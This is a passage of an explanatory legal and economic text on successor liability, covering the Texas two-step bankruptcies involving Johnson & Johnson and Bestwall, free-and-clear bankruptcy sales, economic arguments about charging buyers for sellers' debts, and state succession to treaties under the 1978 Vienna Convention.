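| The other 8 | No right to a job, unless Birch rejected them for being in the union | Their contracts pass to Birch too |
| Unpaid overtime of 6,000 | Alder owes it | Birch owes it, and national law may keep Alder liable as well |
| A raise that the union and Alder agree on after the change | Does not bind Birch | Does not bind Birch if it had no part in the negotiations |

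The American result changes if Birch tells all 20 cleaners that they will keep their jobs and doesn't mention pay. Birch then becomes a "perfectly clear" successor and has to consult the union before it cuts the rate. Some places also protect the jobs themselves. California requires a new cleaning contractor to keep its predecessor's workers for a 60-day trial period, and New York City requires 90 days.

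## How do companies escape obligations by splitting, selling or going bankrupt?

Companies use three main legal routes to separate a business from what it owes. Some state laws let a company divide itself and assign its debts to one of the parts. The company can then put that part into bankruptcy, which halts the lawsuits against it. A bankrupt company can also sell its business under a court order that frees the buyer from earlier claims. Courts have limited all three routes, and Johnson & Johnson, the best-known user of the first two, failed three times.

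### Dividing a company by statute

A divisive merger splits one company into two or more. Texas has allowed this since 1989. Under chapter 10 of its Business Organizations Code, the company adopts a plan that assigns each asset and each debt to one of the resulting companies. Creditors have no vote on the plan. The company that receives a debt becomes the primary debtor, and the other new companies generally don't owe it. If the plan leaves out a debt, all the resulting companies owe it.

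Delaware added a similar procedure for limited liability companies in 2018, in section 18-217 of its Limited Liability Company Act. A corporation must convert into a limited liability company before using it. To protect creditors, a named contact must tell any creditor who asks which company now owes its debt, for six years after the split. If a court finds that the split was a fraudulent transfer, all the resulting companies are jointly liable for the debt. Older contracts that restrict mergers or asset transfers also restrict divisions.

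Texas relies on general fraudulent transfer law, with its badges of fraud. But its statute provides that assets pass to the new companies without any transfer having occurred, so a company might argue that there was no transfer to challenge as fraudulent. Chapter 10 also preserves creditors' existing rights, and that provision should prevail, because otherwise any company could defeat its unpaid creditors by adopting a plan.

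Suppose Marlow Tile has property worth $900 million, owes its bank and suppliers $100 million, and expects to pay $600 million to people injured by its old products. It splits into New Marlow, which gets $850 million of the property and the bank and supplier debts, and Marlow Claims, which gets $50 million and all the injury claims. The injured people are now $550 million short, and a court would very likely treat the split as fraudulent.

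Marlow's lawyers can fix this with a funding agreement, in which New Marlow promises to pay whatever Marlow Claims can't, up to New Marlow's own net value of $750 million. On paper, $800 million is available for the injury claims, as it was before the split. Marlow benefits when Marlow Claims files for bankruptcy, because the injured people have to stop suing while New Marlow goes on paying its suppliers and shareholders.

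### Johnson & Johnson's first two attempts

Lawyers call this combination of a divisive merger and a bankruptcy the Texas two-step. Johnson & Johnson tried it after tens of thousands of people sued, saying its talc baby powder contained asbestos and had given them cancer. The company denies this. A Texas divisive merger left a new company, LTL Management, with the talc claims and funding arrangements but no operating assets (Scott, Gavant and Gross, 2023, *Opinion Alert*). In October 2021, LTL filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company reorganize its debts while it stays in business.

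In *In re LTL Management LLC* (2023), Judge Ambro of the Third Circuit ordered LTL's bankruptcy case dismissed. The bankruptcy statute does not explicitly require good faith, but the Third Circuit has long read that requirement into it, and Ambro held that only a company in financial distress can meet it. Under a funding agreement, LTL could call on at least $61.5 billion from Johnson & Johnson and another subsidiary. Ambro compared the agreement to "an ATM disguised as a contract" (quoted in Reorg, 2023). According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Third Circuit Reverses and Dismisses J&J’s ‘Baby Powder’ Chapter 11 Case*, he also noted that the parent had about $400 billion in equity value and had paid its shareholders $13 billion in two years.

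Much of the evidence against LTL came from LTL itself and its parent, Johnson & Johnson. LTL's lawyer had told the bankruptcy court that $2 billion was more than the company could reasonably owe for talc. The bankruptcy judge had feared far larger sums, partly because the jury in Ingham had awarded billions of dollars to 22 women. But Ingham was one of 49 trials before the bankruptcy, and Johnson & Johnson had called it unrepresentative. Ambro left open whether a divisive merger made to get rid of liabilities is always improper.

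LTL filed for bankruptcy again about two hours after the first case ended. In between, it had replaced its funding agreement with a weaker one. Johnson & Johnson now guaranteed payment only through a bankruptcy plan. LTL's chief legal officer admitted that the change was meant to answer the court's concerns, which the Third Circuit took to mean putting LTL in financial distress. Johnson & Johnson offered $8.9 billion over 25 years, but the bankruptcy judge dismissed the case in July 2023. The Third Circuit agreed a year later that a remote possibility of future insolvency was not enough to justify bankruptcy.

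LTL's two cases exposed a weakness in the strategy. A more generous funding agreement makes it harder to argue that the split cheated creditors, but also harder to show that the new company is in financial distress, because it can pay them. LTL's second filing was hard to defend because the company faced thousands of cancer claims and had given up a valuable right to money, apparently to qualify for bankruptcy.

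### The limit on protecting companies outside bankruptcy

Johnson & Johnson also wanted protection for itself, although only its subsidiary was bankrupt. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court made such protection much harder to get.

Purdue made the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Members of the Sackler family, which owned the company, took about $11 billion out of it before it went bankrupt. They offered to pay up to $6 billion into its bankruptcy plan if the plan ended the opioid lawsuits against them, including suits by people who had not agreed. The Supreme Court rejected the plan by five votes to four. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the bankruptcy statute lets a court release the bankrupt company from its debts, but does not let it release anyone else from claims without the claimants' consent.

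Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting, feared that victims would lose the settlement and then race each other to court to recover what they could. The risk was real, but the Sacklers made a larger offer of up to $7 billion, and in November 2025 a judge approved a new plan that releases them only from the claims of people who consent.

The Court did not define consent or decide whether a plan that paid the claims in full could release a third party. Congress had also made an exception for asbestos in section 524(g) of the bankruptcy statute, which lets a court send present and future claims to a trust and protect certain related companies. At least 75 percent of the claimants who vote must approve.

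### Red River and the settlement that followed

In September 2024, Johnson & Johnson tried a third time to resolve its talc claims through bankruptcy. A new subsidiary, Red River Talc, filed in Houston, where the Third Circuit's decisions are not binding. The plan offered about $9 billion for some 90,000 claims, mainly over ovarian cancer, and the company reported that 83 percent of claimants supported it.

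Judge Lopez rejected the plan in March 2025 after a two-week trial. He found that the company had given thousands of claimants an unreasonably short time to vote in order to reach "75% at any cost" (quoted by ABI). Red River argued that its plan fell into one of the gaps left by Purdue because it paid claimants in full. Cadwalader's *Johnson & Johnson’s “Red River” Bankruptcy Strategy Sinks on Third-Party Release Issues* (2025) reports that Lopez refused to recognize a "full pay" exception. He dismissed the case for several reasons combined and said that no single one required dismissal, so the ruling does not forbid two-steps in Texas.

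The lawsuits resumed, and in October 2025 a California jury awarded $966 million to the family of one woman. In July 2026, Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay about $5.5 billion outside bankruptcy. According to The Tribune's *Johnson & Johnson announces $5.5 billion settlement of talc lawsuits*, the deal covers 99.75 percent of the remaining talc claims and becomes final only if 95 percent of the ovarian cancer claimants accept it.

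The $5.5 billion is less than the $9 billion offered in Red River, but it covers only people who have already sued. Financial Express' *Johnson & Johnson’s $5.5 billion talc lawsuit settlement* reports that Chris Seeger, one of the claimants' lawyers, estimated that payments could arrive within 18 months, compared with more than a decade under the earlier plans. He also said the total could pass $7 billion because the deal has no cap. The lower total doesn't show that bankruptcy would have treated claimants better, because they were bargaining from a weak position after a federal judge had just questioned whether individual women could prove that talc caused their cancer.

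### Why Bestwall is still in bankruptcy

The paper and building products company Georgia-Pacific was the first to use the two-step. In 2017 it moved its asbestos claims into a new company, Bestwall, with a funding agreement, and Bestwall filed for bankruptcy in North Carolina. Federal courts there follow the Fourth Circuit, which since 1989 has required opponents seeking dismissal for bad faith to prove both that the company acted in bad faith and that it has no realistic hope of reorganizing. Funding from a rich backer gives a company that hope, so the kind of agreement that led the Third Circuit to dismiss LTL's case helps Bestwall avoid dismissal.

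Claimants have tried for years to get a ruling on the two-step itself. In August 2025 the Fourth Circuit rejected their latest attempt, but it decided only a question of jurisdiction. It expressly declined to judge the technique, according to Mondaq's *US Supreme Court Asked to Review Bestwall’s Texas Two-Step*. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on June 1, 2026.

Bestwall has been in bankruptcy for nearly nine years, and the claimants have asked for an independent trustee to take control. Law360's *Asbestos Spinoff Battles Bid For Trustee Takeover In Ch. 11* reports that Bestwall's chief legal officer admitted the company was exploring more bankruptcy filings but denied that it would abandon the current one.

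The Supreme Court has another chance to settle the disagreement. The building materials company CertainTeed also put its asbestos claims into a subsidiary, DBMP, which filed for bankruptcy in North Carolina. The claimants lost in the Fourth Circuit, and in September 2026 they asked the justices to decide whether a financially healthy company may use the technique (Wittenberg 2026, *Asbestos Claimants Ask Justices To Take On 'Texas Two-Step'*). The attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia support the claimants (Sullivan 2026, *State AGs Take Aim At 'Texas Two-Step' In Brief To Justices*).

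### One court or many juries?

Supporters of the two-step argue that a single bankruptcy court can treat injured people more equally than thousands of separate trials can. The talc verdicts support this argument. Ingham's 22 plaintiffs won a multibillion-dollar award, while most of the other women whose cases reached a jury won nothing that survived an appeal. A bankruptcy plan can pay people with the same illness similar amounts and set aside money for those who fall ill later.

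Randi Ellis, the court-appointed representative for future claimants in Red River, raised the argument about people who fall ill later when she asked Lopez to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *Future Claims Rep for J&J Loses Bid to Revive Bankruptcy Plan* (2025) reports that he refused. The 2026 settlement confirms part of her worry, because it sets nothing aside for future claimants. They can still sue Johnson & Johnson, though, and it is rich enough to pay, so losing the plan matters much less to them than it would if the company were close to collapse.

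There is little evidence that these bankruptcies resolve claims quickly, as promised. Bestwall's claimants have waited since 2017, and the talc lawsuits stalled for more than three years during Johnson & Johnson's failed bankruptcies. Delay helps the company in negotiations, because a person dying of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, may accept less money to receive it while alive.

Critics also object that a healthy company gets the benefits of bankruptcy without its burdens. A bankrupt company normally needs a court's permission for major decisions, and its shareholders usually receive nothing until creditors have been paid. In a two-step, those restrictions apply to a subsidiary with almost no business, while the parent can keep paying dividends. Ambro's opinion supports this objection, since he held that claimants should lose their chance at a jury trial only when a company's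 financial distress makes it necessary.

The argument for handling all claims in one court is much stronger when a company can't pay everyone, because the first people to win verdicts would leave less money for the rest. A parent that can pay could still offer a single settlement outside bankruptcy, as Johnson & Johnson did, although it would have to persuade claimants to join.

### Sales free and clear

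The third route is to sell the working business and leave the claims with the bankrupt seller. Section 363(f) of the bankruptcy statute allows a sale of property free of any other party's "interest in such property" if one of five conditions is met, for example if the holder consents or could be legally compelled to accept money instead. The interest normally transfers to the money from the sale. If a bank has a mortgage on a bankrupt company's warehouse, the buyer gets the warehouse without the mortgage and the bank has a claim on the money.

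A mortgage is plainly an interest in the warehouse, but a claim that the buyer should answer for the seller's wrongs is harder to classify. The Third Circuit faced that problem in *In re Trans World Airlines* (2003), after American Airlines bought most of the bankrupt airline TWA. Workers who had filed discrimination charges wanted American to honor TWA's obligations, as did flight attendants to whom TWA had promised travel vouchers when it settled a lawsuit over its treatment of pregnant employees.

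The court held that both groups had interests in TWA's property because their claims arose from the operation of the assets that American had bought. This is a very broad reading of "interests," since almost any claim against a company arises from running its business. People would not ordinarily say that a worker who suffered discrimination has an interest in the company's airplanes.

The court's other, stronger reason was that workers who could collect from American would have done better than creditors who ranked equally with them or above them. Discrimination claims are ordinary unsecured debts, which are paid only after debts with higher priority. American would also have offered less for TWA, leaving less money for the other creditors. The bankruptcy judge had found that without the sale TWA would probably have closed, eliminating about 20,000 jobs.

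A free-and-clear order can defeat successor liability theories that would bind the same buyer outside bankruptcy, including those from Michigan and California that protect people injured by defective products. Whether cutting off such claims is efficient depends on how it affects prices and safety.

### Claimants who never heard about the sale

General Motors filed for bankruptcy in June 2009. Within about six weeks, it sold its main business to a new company backed by the U.S. government, known as New GM. The bankruptcy court's sale order freed New GM from most claims against the original company, Old GM, although New GM agreed to cover accidents after the sale, even in cars Old GM had made.

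In 2014 New GM began recalling millions of cars because their ignition switches could slip out of position while someone was driving, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. People hurt before the sale, and owners who said their cars had lost value, sued New GM. The company argued that the 2009 order protected it.

The Second Circuit agreed in *In re Motors Liquidation Company* (2016) that the order covered successor claims of this kind, but held that New GM could not enforce it against these people because Old GM had not given them proper notice. A company may notify unknown claimants through newspapers, but it must contact those it knows about or could identify with reasonable effort. Old GM knew or should have known about the switches, and federal law required it to keep records of its cars' first owners so it could reach them for recalls.

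New GM argued that notice would have made no difference, since the bankruptcy court would have approved the sale anyway. The Second Circuit was not convinced. Other groups had objected in 2009 and won concessions, and the government badly wanted the sale to succeed, so people whose cars had defective switches might also have won concessions.

The order also did not protect New GM from claims over its own conduct after the sale, or from claims by people who bought used Old GM cars after the sale and had no earlier connection with the company. The claimants who won on notice gained only the right to sue, and still had to prove their cases, including that New GM was legally Old GM's successor.

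The ruling gives buyers a good reason to look for hidden defects before a sale, since a sale order protects them only against people who had a fair chance to object. It works less well for people nobody can identify or notify yet, such as someone who will develop cancer in ten years, so asbestos cases use a representative for future claimants.

### Who owns the claim against the buyer?

Some businesses are sold long before the seller goes bankrupt, without any court order to protect the buyer. In the Third Circuit's *In re Whittaker Clark & Daniels Inc* (2026), Judge Ambro had to decide who could pursue the buyer after the seller went bankrupt.

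Whittaker and its affiliates had sold talc that contained asbestos. In 2004 three of the companies sold nearly all their operating assets to the chemical distributor Brenntag for about $200 million in cash. Brenntag did not take on the asbestos and environmental claims, which stayed with the sellers, now shell companies. They went bankrupt in 2023, soon after a jury awarded one woman $29 million. By then it was too late for most claims that the sale had been a fraudulent transfer, because the bankruptcy statute's own rule covers only the previous two years and state laws typically allow four.

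The companies instead threatened Brenntag with successor claims, including claims under the product-line theory from *Ray v. Alad*, and Brenntag agreed to pay about $535 million to settle them all. A committee representing the talc victims objected that the product-line claims belonged to the victims. If so, the companies had no right to settle those claims, and the victims wouldn't have to share the proceeds with other creditors.

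The Third Circuit ruled for the companies in September 2025 and again in a revised opinion in April 2026. Judge Ambro distinguished the victims' individual cancers, which came from Whittaker's talc, from the basis for Brenntag's possible liability as a successor. That liability would arise from Brenntag's purchase of the business, which had removed assets that every creditor might have collected from. He compared this with a fraudulent transfer claim, which a bankrupt company pursues on behalf of all its creditors.

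The comparison with fraudulent transfer law is weak in one respect. When that law doesn't depend on bad intent, it deals with sales for too little money, but the California court in *Ray* made the buyer liable even though the price was adequate. An unpaid supplier could not have used the *Ray* theory at all, yet under Ambro's ruling the supplier may share in any money recovered under it. Ambro's more persuasive argument is that, without his ruling, states could give favored groups of creditors first claim on a bankrupt company's lost assets.

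The ruling also narrows the effect of Purdue. A bankrupt company can't release other people's claims against a third party, but it can settle claims that it owns. A buyer can therefore pay the bankrupt company once and, as Dechert advises its clients, avoid fighting each injured person separately. Sullivan & Cromwell points out that a court still has to approve the settlement and can reject a payment that is too small.

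In October 2025, the attorneys general of 14 states and the District of Columbia objected that the first version of the talc bankruptcy ruling threatened victims' ownership of their claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *States Urge Appeals Court to Rethink Talc Bankruptcy Decision* (2025). In August 2026, the talc committee asked the Supreme Court to review the revised ruling.

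## Should a successor have to pay for its predecessor's acts?

Making a successor pay is mainly an indirect way of making the seller's owners pay. A buyer that expects to inherit claims offers less for the business, so the owners lose roughly what the claims will cost. The rule works well when both sides can estimate the claims. When they can't, it may prevent a good sale or give the owners a reason to break up a working business. Several scholars would rather collect from the owners directly.

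### How the cost reaches the seller

Matheson's *Successor Liability* (2011) uses the sale of a car to show how successor liability affects price. If the buyer had to take over the seller's unpaid $9,000 bank loan, he would offer about $500 for the car instead of $9,500. A seller who would have repaid the bank out of the $9,500 ends up with $500 either way, so only a seller who never meant to repay is worse off.

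When the injuries haven't happened yet, the lower price also gives a company a reason to be careful. Suppose a manufacturer's business would be worth 100 to a buyer if its old products never hurt anyone. Those products will probably lead to claims of 20, and spending 12 on better safety guards would have cut that to 5. If the buyer inherits no claims and the manufacturer dissolves after the sale, the owners end up with 100 without the guards and 88 with them. If the buyer inherits the claims, it pays 80 without the guards and 95 with them. After paying for the guards, the owners then have 83, which is 3 more than they would have without them.

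Someone who can't pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell. Hansmann and Kraakman apply it to companies in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so they spend too little on safety and enter dangerous industries even where the harm outweighs the benefit. They also have little reason to insure against a loss far larger than the company is worth, because most of the insurance money would go to other people. A rich company can make itself judgment-proof by selling its assets and distributing the money before the claims arrive.

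The price a buyer pays can reflect only risks that somebody could have discovered. *Products Liability, Corporate Structure and Bankruptcy* (Schwartz 1985) separates "knowable" risks from "remote" ones. Schwartz argues that liability reduces accidents only when the risks are knowable, and that liability for remote risks leads to the kind of trouble seen in the asbestos cases. He is right about prevention, since nobody takes precautions against a danger they couldn't have found. He also thinks that victims of remote risks have no good moral claim against private companies. That is more doubtful when a company profited from the product that hurt them, but their claim is weaker against a buyer who paid full price because nobody knew of the danger.

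Sellers must also be able to foresee the rule for it to influence them. Robert Hamilton, who worked on company acquisitions in the late 1950s and early 1960s, recalled in *Reflections on Successor Liability* (1989) that strict liability for manufacturers was then virtually unknown and that lawyers thought they understood the rules on successors. When the original Sheridan company sold its press business in 1964, its owners probably did not accept a lower price to account for future injuries. Making Harris pay could therefore influence later sellers, but it could not have influenced Sheridan.

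### Does charging the buyer prevent anything?

In a 1986 article, law professor Michael Green objected to successor liability because a company's buyer had no part in designing the old product and can't make it safer afterward. Matheson agrees and, citing Green, adds that successor liability deters the seller twice over.

Neither point defeats the price argument. The buyer doesn't have to prevent anything, because its lower offer gives the seller a reason to. The seller would face a double burden only if it accepted a lower price and still expected to pay the claims itself, and a company about to dissolve doesn't expect to pay them. Matheson's own proposed reform relies on the same mechanism. He concludes that shareholders of dissolved companies would receive less from asset sales and should bear that cost.

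His argument is stronger when he says that the buyer's estimate may differ from the seller's. If the buyer guesses too low, it bears the difference, and if it guesses too high, there may be no sale.

### When the owners break up the business

The manufacturer's business is worth 100 as a working whole. Its machines, land and stock would bring only 70 if the owners sold them separately, though buyers of single machines would normally inherit no claims. The expected claims are 20, so a buyer offers 80 for the whole business, and the owners accept because this is more than 70. The owners bear the 20 through the lower price, and the injured people can collect from the buyer.

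Suppose a business is worth 100 intact and 70 in pieces, and a buyer would inherit expected claims of 40. The buyer offers only 60, so the owners sell the pieces, and 30 of value disappears along with the jobs. The injured people get nothing because there is no successor to sue. They would also have got nothing without successor liability, but the business would have survived. Once expected claims pass 30, the rule hurts the owners and workers and helps nobody.

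Being able to break up the business also weakens the owners' incentive to take care. Suppose that preventing the 40 in claims would have cost 32. This would have been worthwhile overall, but it would have left the owners with 68, less than the 70 they can get for the pieces.

In practice the threshold is below 30, because buyers want to be paid for taking on risk. Hansmann and Kraakman cite 1984 figures in which about 27 percent of liability insurance premiums went to loading costs, which are the insurer's expenses and profit. At that rate, insuring fully against expected claims of 20 costs about 27, so the buyer offers about 73. The owners prefer a break-up once expected claims reach about 22.

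Insurance may also run out. An underwriter at the insurer Aetna told Hansmann and Kraakman in 1990 that about a third of its ordinary business policies covered only some $300,000 per accident, and another third about $500,000. A buyer that inherits a claim above the limit has to pay the excess from its own business.

The legal uncertainty adds to the cost. Amsted Industries bought the assets of a power press manufacturer in 1962 and sold that part of its business in 1975. According to Matheson, it then litigated successor liability thirteen times, in ten states, over presses it had neither made nor sold, a risk no buyer could have priced sensibly in 1962. It won ten cases and lost three, one each under continuity of enterprise, the product-line theory and de facto merger.

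### When the seller knows more than the buyer

Kuney's 2007 survey of successor liability mentions another justification, that a buyer who takes the benefits of a business should also take its burdens, much as a buyer of land takes it subject to a neighbor's right of way. Matheson dismisses this as a conclusion rather than an argument. Still, the comparison helps show that a buyer needs a way to find these burdens before paying. A buyer of land can look up most rights of way, but a buyer of a ladder company has no public register of defective ladders to check.

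*Successor Liability and Asymmetric Information* (Choi, 2007) models how a buyer's knowledge of the liability affects sales and the seller's care. If the buyer knows as much as the seller, every worthwhile sale goes ahead and the seller takes the right amount of care. If the seller knows more, some worthwhile sales fail and the seller takes too little care.

For example, a buyer that can't tell whether the manufacturer installed good safety guards might assume claims of 20 and offer 80 either way. Owners who spent 12 on the guards would keep only 68, so they would do better not to install them. If the buyer assumes claims of 35 instead, it offers 65, and even the careful owners sell the business in pieces, although their products will cause claims of only 5.

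Choi would have courts raise the damages against the seller and lower them against the buyer. An earlier working paper, *Optimal Successor Liability*, also concluded that raising damages against a surviving seller is better than increasing the buyer's liability. But the hardest cases are those in which the seller no longer exists.

The buyer and seller can solve part of the problem by contract. *The Market for Corporate Criminals* points out that buyers can shift inherited private claims back to the seller this way, but not criminal punishment. A careful manufacturer could promise to repay any claims above 5, which a careless one would be reluctant to do. Since the promise is worthless once the seller has paid out its money, the buyer would probably want part of the price held back for several years. Owners of a small company who want to retire may not agree to wait.

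It is hard to say how often successor liability causes companies to break up. Matheson cites a 1982 case in which Florida's highest court relied on expert testimony that small companies made up 90 percent of the country's manufacturers. The court feared that these companies would liquidate instead of selling, but this was a prediction rather than a count of actual liquidations.

Hansmann and Kraakman cite a 1990 study by Ringleb and Wiggins, who found that between 1967 and 1980 small companies formed noticeably faster in hazardous industries than in industry overall. This suggests that owners organize their businesses to limit what injured people can collect. But Ringleb and Wiggins didn't report how many of the new companies were subsidiaries of larger ones. They also didn't measure how much less buyers pay for a company when they expect to inherit claims against it, which matters most to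 the argument for successor liability.

### Can a sale leave injured people better off?

In its 1997 Restatement, the American Law Institute gave a different reason for rejecting the broader theories. If the manufacturer had stayed in business, its victims could have collected at most what it was worth. Suppose it was worth 100 and its old products caused claims of 200. The manufacturer could pay only 100, but a large buyer might have to pay all 200. The Institute called the extra money a windfall, and noted that no single court can keep total payments within the value of the business, because people sue separately in different states.

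A buyer can often limit the problem by putting the business into a separate subsidiary, so that it risks only that business. With the same one-in-ten chance, the claims would cost the buyer an average of 10 instead of 20, so it could offer 90. Injured people would be in about the same position as if the manufacturer had never been sold, which is a reasonable aim for the rule.

### Collecting from the owners instead

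The injured person also has nobody to sue if the owners close the business and divide its assets without selling it. Many proposals therefore deal with dissolution rather than the buyer's liability.

Corporate law already lets people recover from the shareholders of a dissolved company for a limited time, usually up to the amount each shareholder received. Matheson reports that the Model Business Corporation Act, the basis for 31 states' laws in 2011, first allowed two years, then five from 1984 and three from 2000. Charles Turner lost his hands a little more than five years after the original Sheridan dissolved, too late for any of these periods. Herbert Ray fell from his ladder less than seven months after the old Alad filed its dissolution papers, so he would have had time to sue under any of them.

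Green proposed that a company should not be able to dissolve or pay out its assets until it had made adequate provision for future product claims. It could buy insurance, have the buyer agree to take on the claims, or protect the people it might injure in some other way. Hansmann and Kraakman would go further and abolish limited liability for torts, which are wrongs such as causing an injury. Shareholders would owe any damages the company couldn't pay, in proportion to their shares. Contract creditors would still have no claim on shareholders, and a buyer would owe only what it had agreed to take on.

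Both proposals remove the reason to break up the business, because the owners bear the claims whether they sell it whole or in pieces. If expected claims are 40, the owners keep 60 by selling it whole and 30 by selling the pieces.

| Who pays the claims | Expected claims of 20 | Expected claims of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, once the seller dissolves | Sold whole: owners keep 100, injured people get 0 | Sold whole: owners keep 100, injured people get 0 |
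| The buyer of the whole business | Sold whole: owners keep 80, injured people get 20 | Broken up: owners keep 70, injured people get 0 |
| The owners, after any sale or break-up | Sold whole: owners keep 80, injured people get 20 | Sold whole: owners keep 60, injured people get 40 |

The bottom row assumes that somebody can collect from the owners. LoPucki, in *Against Limited Liability*, objects that proportional liability could take thousands of lawsuits. He would instead hold liable whoever controlled the company when it committed the wrong, usually in a single suit. His approach also deals with a weakness in the price argument, which is that the owners at the time of a sale may not be the ones who profited from the company's unsafe products.

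Hansmann and Kraakman accept that some small companies would close because they couldn't buy enough insurance. They see this as an advantage, since such companies survive only because their victims in effect subsidize them.

Matheson criticizes Green's plan because it would hold up legitimate payments to shareholders, sets no end date, and relies on insurance that companies may not be able to buy. A legislature could easily add an end date, but the insurance problem is more serious because nobody knows how much to set aside for injuries that might happen in thirty years.

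In a 1984 article on successor liability, Mark Roe proposed that the buyer pay only if the seller disappeared without insurance for claims up to the full value of its assets. Roe admitted that fairly priced insurance might not be available, and Matheson replies that the law might as well hold the buyer liable from the start. But where insurance is available, Roe's plan lets the buyer complete the purchase knowing that it owes nothing, and Matheson's approach would give up that benefit. Green's rule and Roe's would work better together than either would alone. Requiring provision for claims before any dissolution would discourage break-ups, and the buyer would pay only if that provision fell short.

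### Matheson's single rule

Matheson wants Congress to replace the existing theories with one rule. A buyer would take on all the seller's liabilities, as in a merger, if the sale left the seller without a significant continuing business. Otherwise, the buyer would owe only what it agreed to take on. The seller would count as having a significant continuing business if the part it kept accounted for at least 25 percent of its total assets and 25 percent of either its revenue or its pre-tax income.

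Matheson's rule would end disputes like Amsted's, but owners who expect large claims could sell just under three quarters of the business and run down the rest, and the buyer would owe nothing. The rule also covers every kind of debt, including contract debts that exceed the value of the business. Hale Printing was worth $600,000 and owed $900,000. Corwin Press would have inherited the full $900,000 even if it had paid a fair price in cash, so no sensible buyer would have bought the business outside bankruptcy. Matheson concedes that some sales may not happen because buyers can't predict what they will owe.

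### When the name is worth protecting

A new owner may keep old promises even if no law requires it, because the company's name is worth money. The economist David Kreps explained how in his 1990 essay *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*. Customers often have to trust a company before they can check its work, and they stop trusting it when they learn that it has let people down. Even an owner who plans to retire next year has a reason to keep customers' trust if she can sell the name, because a buyer will pay well for it only while customers trust it. The buyer then has the same reason, since he will one day want to sell the name too.

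By the same reasoning, a buyer may keep promises made before a sale. Suppose a toolmaker's new owner would have to spend 10 to honor the old warranties, and the name will bring in an extra 25 as long as customers trust it. Refusing to honor the warranties would save 10 but could cost 25. This may partly explain why New GM agreed to cover accidents that happened after the sale in cars made by Old GM, although other groups were also bargaining for concessions.

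Reputation gives much less protection when the claims are larger. If the warranties would cost 40, the new owner does better to drop the name and lose the 25. Reputation also works only if customers hear about the broken promise and care about it. The worker in Foster probably never chose the machine that injured her, and a factory manager buying a new machine might never learn how the company treated her. The name can also go to someone other than the person running the business, as it did when two buyers divided up Hunter Boot.

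Kreps's argument also depends on there being a future buyer for the name. If everyone knows that a name will disappear in ten years, its last owner has no resale value to protect, so customers have no reason to trust that owner. The last owner therefore won't pay much for the name, and the previous owner loses the reason to look after it.

In *What's in a Name?* (1999), Steven Tadelis models a market for company names in which customers don't notice when a company changes hands. He shows that reliable owners can't be the only buyers of good names. If they were, customers would trust every good name completely, the names would be worth more, and unreliable owners would want them too. A customer who relies on an old name therefore can't be sure that its present owner, who may have bought it recently, is reliable.

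## Which treaties and debts bind a new state?

A new state inherits the boundaries and river regimes that old treaties established. In practice, it keeps most other bilateral treaties only if both it and the other party agree, and it has to negotiate with the other successors over the old state's debts.

In 1978 a United Nations conference tried to replace much of this bargaining with fixed rules. Few states joined the resulting treaty, but lawyers and courts still use it as a starting point.

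### Clean slate or continuity?

The clean-slate rule, under which a new state is not bound by the old state's treaties, protects people who had no say in those treaties. The opposite theory, that treaties continue automatically, protects other countries, which may have opened their markets or built a port because of a treaty and would otherwise lose the treaty's benefits when the new state became independent.

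The choice became urgent in the 1960s as dozens of colonies in Asia and Africa became independent. Many of their governments distrusted the existing law because it had treated colonial rule as legitimate. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that drafts treaties, worked on the problem from 1968, mostly under Sir Humphrey Waldock. Governments adopted the resulting treaty in Vienna in August 1978, and it came into force in November 1996. Dumberry points out in *State Succession to Bilateral Treaties* (2015) that decolonization was nearly over by 1978.

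### What the 1978 Convention provides

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of Treaties* (1978) has different rules depending on how the new state came about.

| Event | Treaties among many states | Treaties between two states |
|---|---|---|
| Territory moves from one existing state to another (article 15) | The old ruler's treaties stop applying there and the new ruler's start | Same |
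| A colony becomes independent (articles 16, 17 and 24) | Do not bind it, but it may opt in | Continue only if both sides agree |
| Two states unite (article 31) | Continue, normally only where they applied before | Same |
| Part of a state breaks away, or the whole state breaks up (article 34) | Continue for each new state | Same |
| A state survives the loss of territory (article 35) | Continue for the rest of it | Same |

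Former colonies get the most freedom. A former colony that wants to stay in a multilateral treaty sends a written notice. It then counts as a party from the day of its independence, although the treaty normally doesn't operate for it until the notice arrives. The other parties can't refuse unless the treaty was meant for a small group or the new state's membership would be incompatible with it. The International Law Commission justified this one-sided option by arguing that the colonial power's acceptance of the treaty for the territory had created a "legal nexus" between the two.

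A bilateral treaty continues for a new state only if that state and the other party both agree, either expressly or through their conduct. The two then have their own treaty, which normally stays the same if the former colonial power and the other party later amend the original.

Colonial powers sometimes had a new government sign a devolution agreement, in which it took over their treaty obligations. Other new governments announced that they would keep applying old treaties temporarily, as Tanganyika did in 1961 for two years. Under articles 8 and 9 of the 1978 Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of Treaties, neither step by itself keeps a treaty in force between the new state and its treaty partners, but a partner that goes on applying the treaty may have accepted its continuation by conduct.

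If two countries unite and only one of them had an extradition treaty with Canada, the treaty survives under article 31. However, it covers only suspects found in the former territory of the country that had the treaty, unless Canada and the new state agree to extend it.

The continuity rules in articles 31, 34 and 35 have the same exceptions. The states concerned can agree otherwise, and a treaty lapses if applying it to the successor would be incompatible with the treaty's purpose or would "radically change the conditions for its operation."

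Under articles 11 and 12, boundaries survive all these events, and so do rights and duties attached to a particular piece of territory, such as a neighbor's right to use a river. Agreements to host foreign military bases are an exception. Under article 5, a clean slate also leaves duties under general international law in place, so a former colony that never joined the Genocide Convention still may not commit genocide.

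### How breakaway states lost the clean slate

In 1972 the Commission planned to give breakaway states the same clean slate as former colonies. Provinces often leave amid violence, and the Commission presumed that they had taken no part in making the old state's treaties. Those treaties would continue to bind new states only when the whole old state dissolved. Two years later, the Commission decided that treaties should continue in both cases, except when a separation resembled decolonization.

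At the 1978 conference, developing countries objected that this exception seemed to favor secessionist movements, and the conference deleted it. As a result, a province that secedes by force inherits the treaties of the state it left, while a colony that leaves peacefully does not.

The Commission had admitted that earlier practice favored a clean slate for breakaway states, so on that point article 34 proposed new law rather than recording existing practice. The difference matters to states outside the Convention, which are bound only by those of its rules that are also customary law, the unwritten law that states accept as binding.

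### Does the treaty partner have to agree?

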